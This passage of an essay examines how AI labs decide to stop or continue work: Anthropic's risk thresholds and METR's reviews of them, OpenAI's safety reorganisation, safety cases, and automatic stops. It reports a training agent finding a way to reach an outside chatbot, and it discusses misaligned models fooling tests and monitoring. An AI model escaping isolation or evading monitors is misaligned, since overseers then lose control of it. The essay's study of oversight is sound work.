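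That flexibility weakens a dissenter's position. Under the old policy, an employee who thought a model had crossed a threshold could point to a promise and ask the company to keep it. Now the employee has to persuade the chief executive and the safety officer that the risks outweigh the benefits, and a change in a model's rating doesn't require the company to do anything.

Thresholds have also kept causing arguments about wording at Anthropic. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". One of its thresholds concerns a rough doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the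 true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

A model that speeds up research by a factor of 1.97 is about as dangerous as one that speeds it up by a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Under the rule Anthropic used in May 2025, plausibly crossing the threshold would have been enough to trigger stronger protections.

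### One risk team or several specialists

Companies disagree about where in the organization to put the person who watches for an approaching threshold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July 2026. Senior staff in other teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, but it also describes specialists who each handle one kind of danger. It told The Next Web that it has research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

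The best argument for a separate team is that it can see dangers that span several specialties. If an agent leaves a password to the company's servers where a customer's contractors can read it, a specialist in misuse and a specialist in theft may each find only half of the problem. A single team is also easier to hold responsible. The Next Web argues that regulators, reporters and staff could name the old team as responsible for a decision, whereas OpenAI hadn't said who would make that decision under the new arrangement.

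A specialist who works beside the engineers, though, hears about a design change while it is still easy to reverse. A separate team may learn of it only from a finished document, and colleagues may treat the team's assessments as paperwork. If Wudaru and Prencipe are right about how people come to identify with their colleagues, the engineers may also listen more readily to someone they work with every day.

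The specialist may also start to see the danger as the product team does, or depend on the product manager for a promotion. NASA deals with this through its technical authorities, which let an engineer work on a project every day but report its problems through a different chain of command. OpenAI's reporting line looks similar up to Jain. But The Next Web also reports that the company moved its safety work back into its research organisation in July, so the specialists may not be independent of the people who train the models.

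A single company's reorganisation, whose details are disputed, can't show which structure works better. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra within weeks of the reported change, so someone there could evidently still interrupt a major project. The company hasn't said who made that decision, and the old team might have made it earlier or later.

### Making the case before work continues

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities are too unpredictable for an argument as rigorous as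 those in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and later ones concern the chance of undetected misalignment and the chance that monitoring would prevent a catastrophe anyway. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough threats. Dissenters can therefore say which claim they think is wrong. For example, someone who thinks the whole team is worried about the wrong danger can dispute Claim 7 without disputing the other seven.

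People can accept most of the evidence in a safety case and still reject its conclusion. Suppose that in its safety case, the company estimates a 10% chance that the AI agent is misaligned despite passing its tests, and expects monitoring to catch four out of five harmful actions. Multiplying 10% by the 20% that monitoring would miss gives a 2% chance of serious harm, below the company's limit of 5%. The misalignment reviewer objects that an agent clever enough to fool the tests would probably fool the monitoring too. If monitoring caught only one in five of that agent's harmful actions, the chance of serious harm would be 8%, and the company would have to stop the release.

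A safety case can also turn into paperwork if the right people formally bear the burden of proof but nobody makes them meet it, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who drew it up had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

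### Stops that need no argument

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A safety review has to examine the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or cancel the release. The most detailed account of these rules from outside the company is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

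During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so its alignment matters much more. A reviewer who fears misalignment therefore has a definite moment to object, before the model leaves isolation.

The incident that led to September's pause suggests that people can be slower to respond than the equipment they use. On 20 September an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking the alert three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI's central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

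Being able to stop work quickly is of little use while people are still discussing whether to stop. OpenAI's more important rule is that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Research models also stop producing output if the control system fails. In both cases the default is to stop, and anyone who wants to continue has to explain why. The rule suits internet access because a computer can detect it, but no computer can yet detect misalignment as reliably, so people still have to argue about whether a model is misaligned.

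OpenAI and its parent foundation make most of the remaining decisions. The company's safety advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release, but the published procedure doesn't require their consent.

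### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's reports have had outside readers since the first one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low, and it was published with an internal review and one by METR. At least once, METR's questions helped the company notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

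The most informative review on who can stop a project is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had written everything they read, so in practice it limited what they could examine. It also had the right to redact or block the review, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made minor changes to its wording and methodology but kept all its conclusions.

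METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, Anthropic's main protection will disappear as its models become more capable. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version left out made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

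Neither Anthropic nor METR has reported that the review changed a decision about a model. It appeared more than two months after the report it assessed, and Mythos 5, one of the main models concerned, had been released in June. Earlier reviews did affect Anthropic's reports. After METR criticised the February report on automated research, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR (2026) expected similar changes to a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Better reports may improve later decisions, but they would not have helped an employee stop a particular release.

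The terms have since improved. Five days before the October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

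| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | One internal report | The private report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's power to redact | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's main conclusion | Risk probably low, but the case for it inadequate | Models improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |

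METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk and say when a redaction mattered to those conclusions. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing a way to build AI faster could worsen the race that METR was measuring. Still, although the new terms let METR see more, it could show the public less of what it saw.

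The British House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish operations, declined to provide the missing information and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Unlike a regulator such as the NRC, which can order a reactor to shut down, METR can only publish its doubts and leave the company to decide what to do about them.
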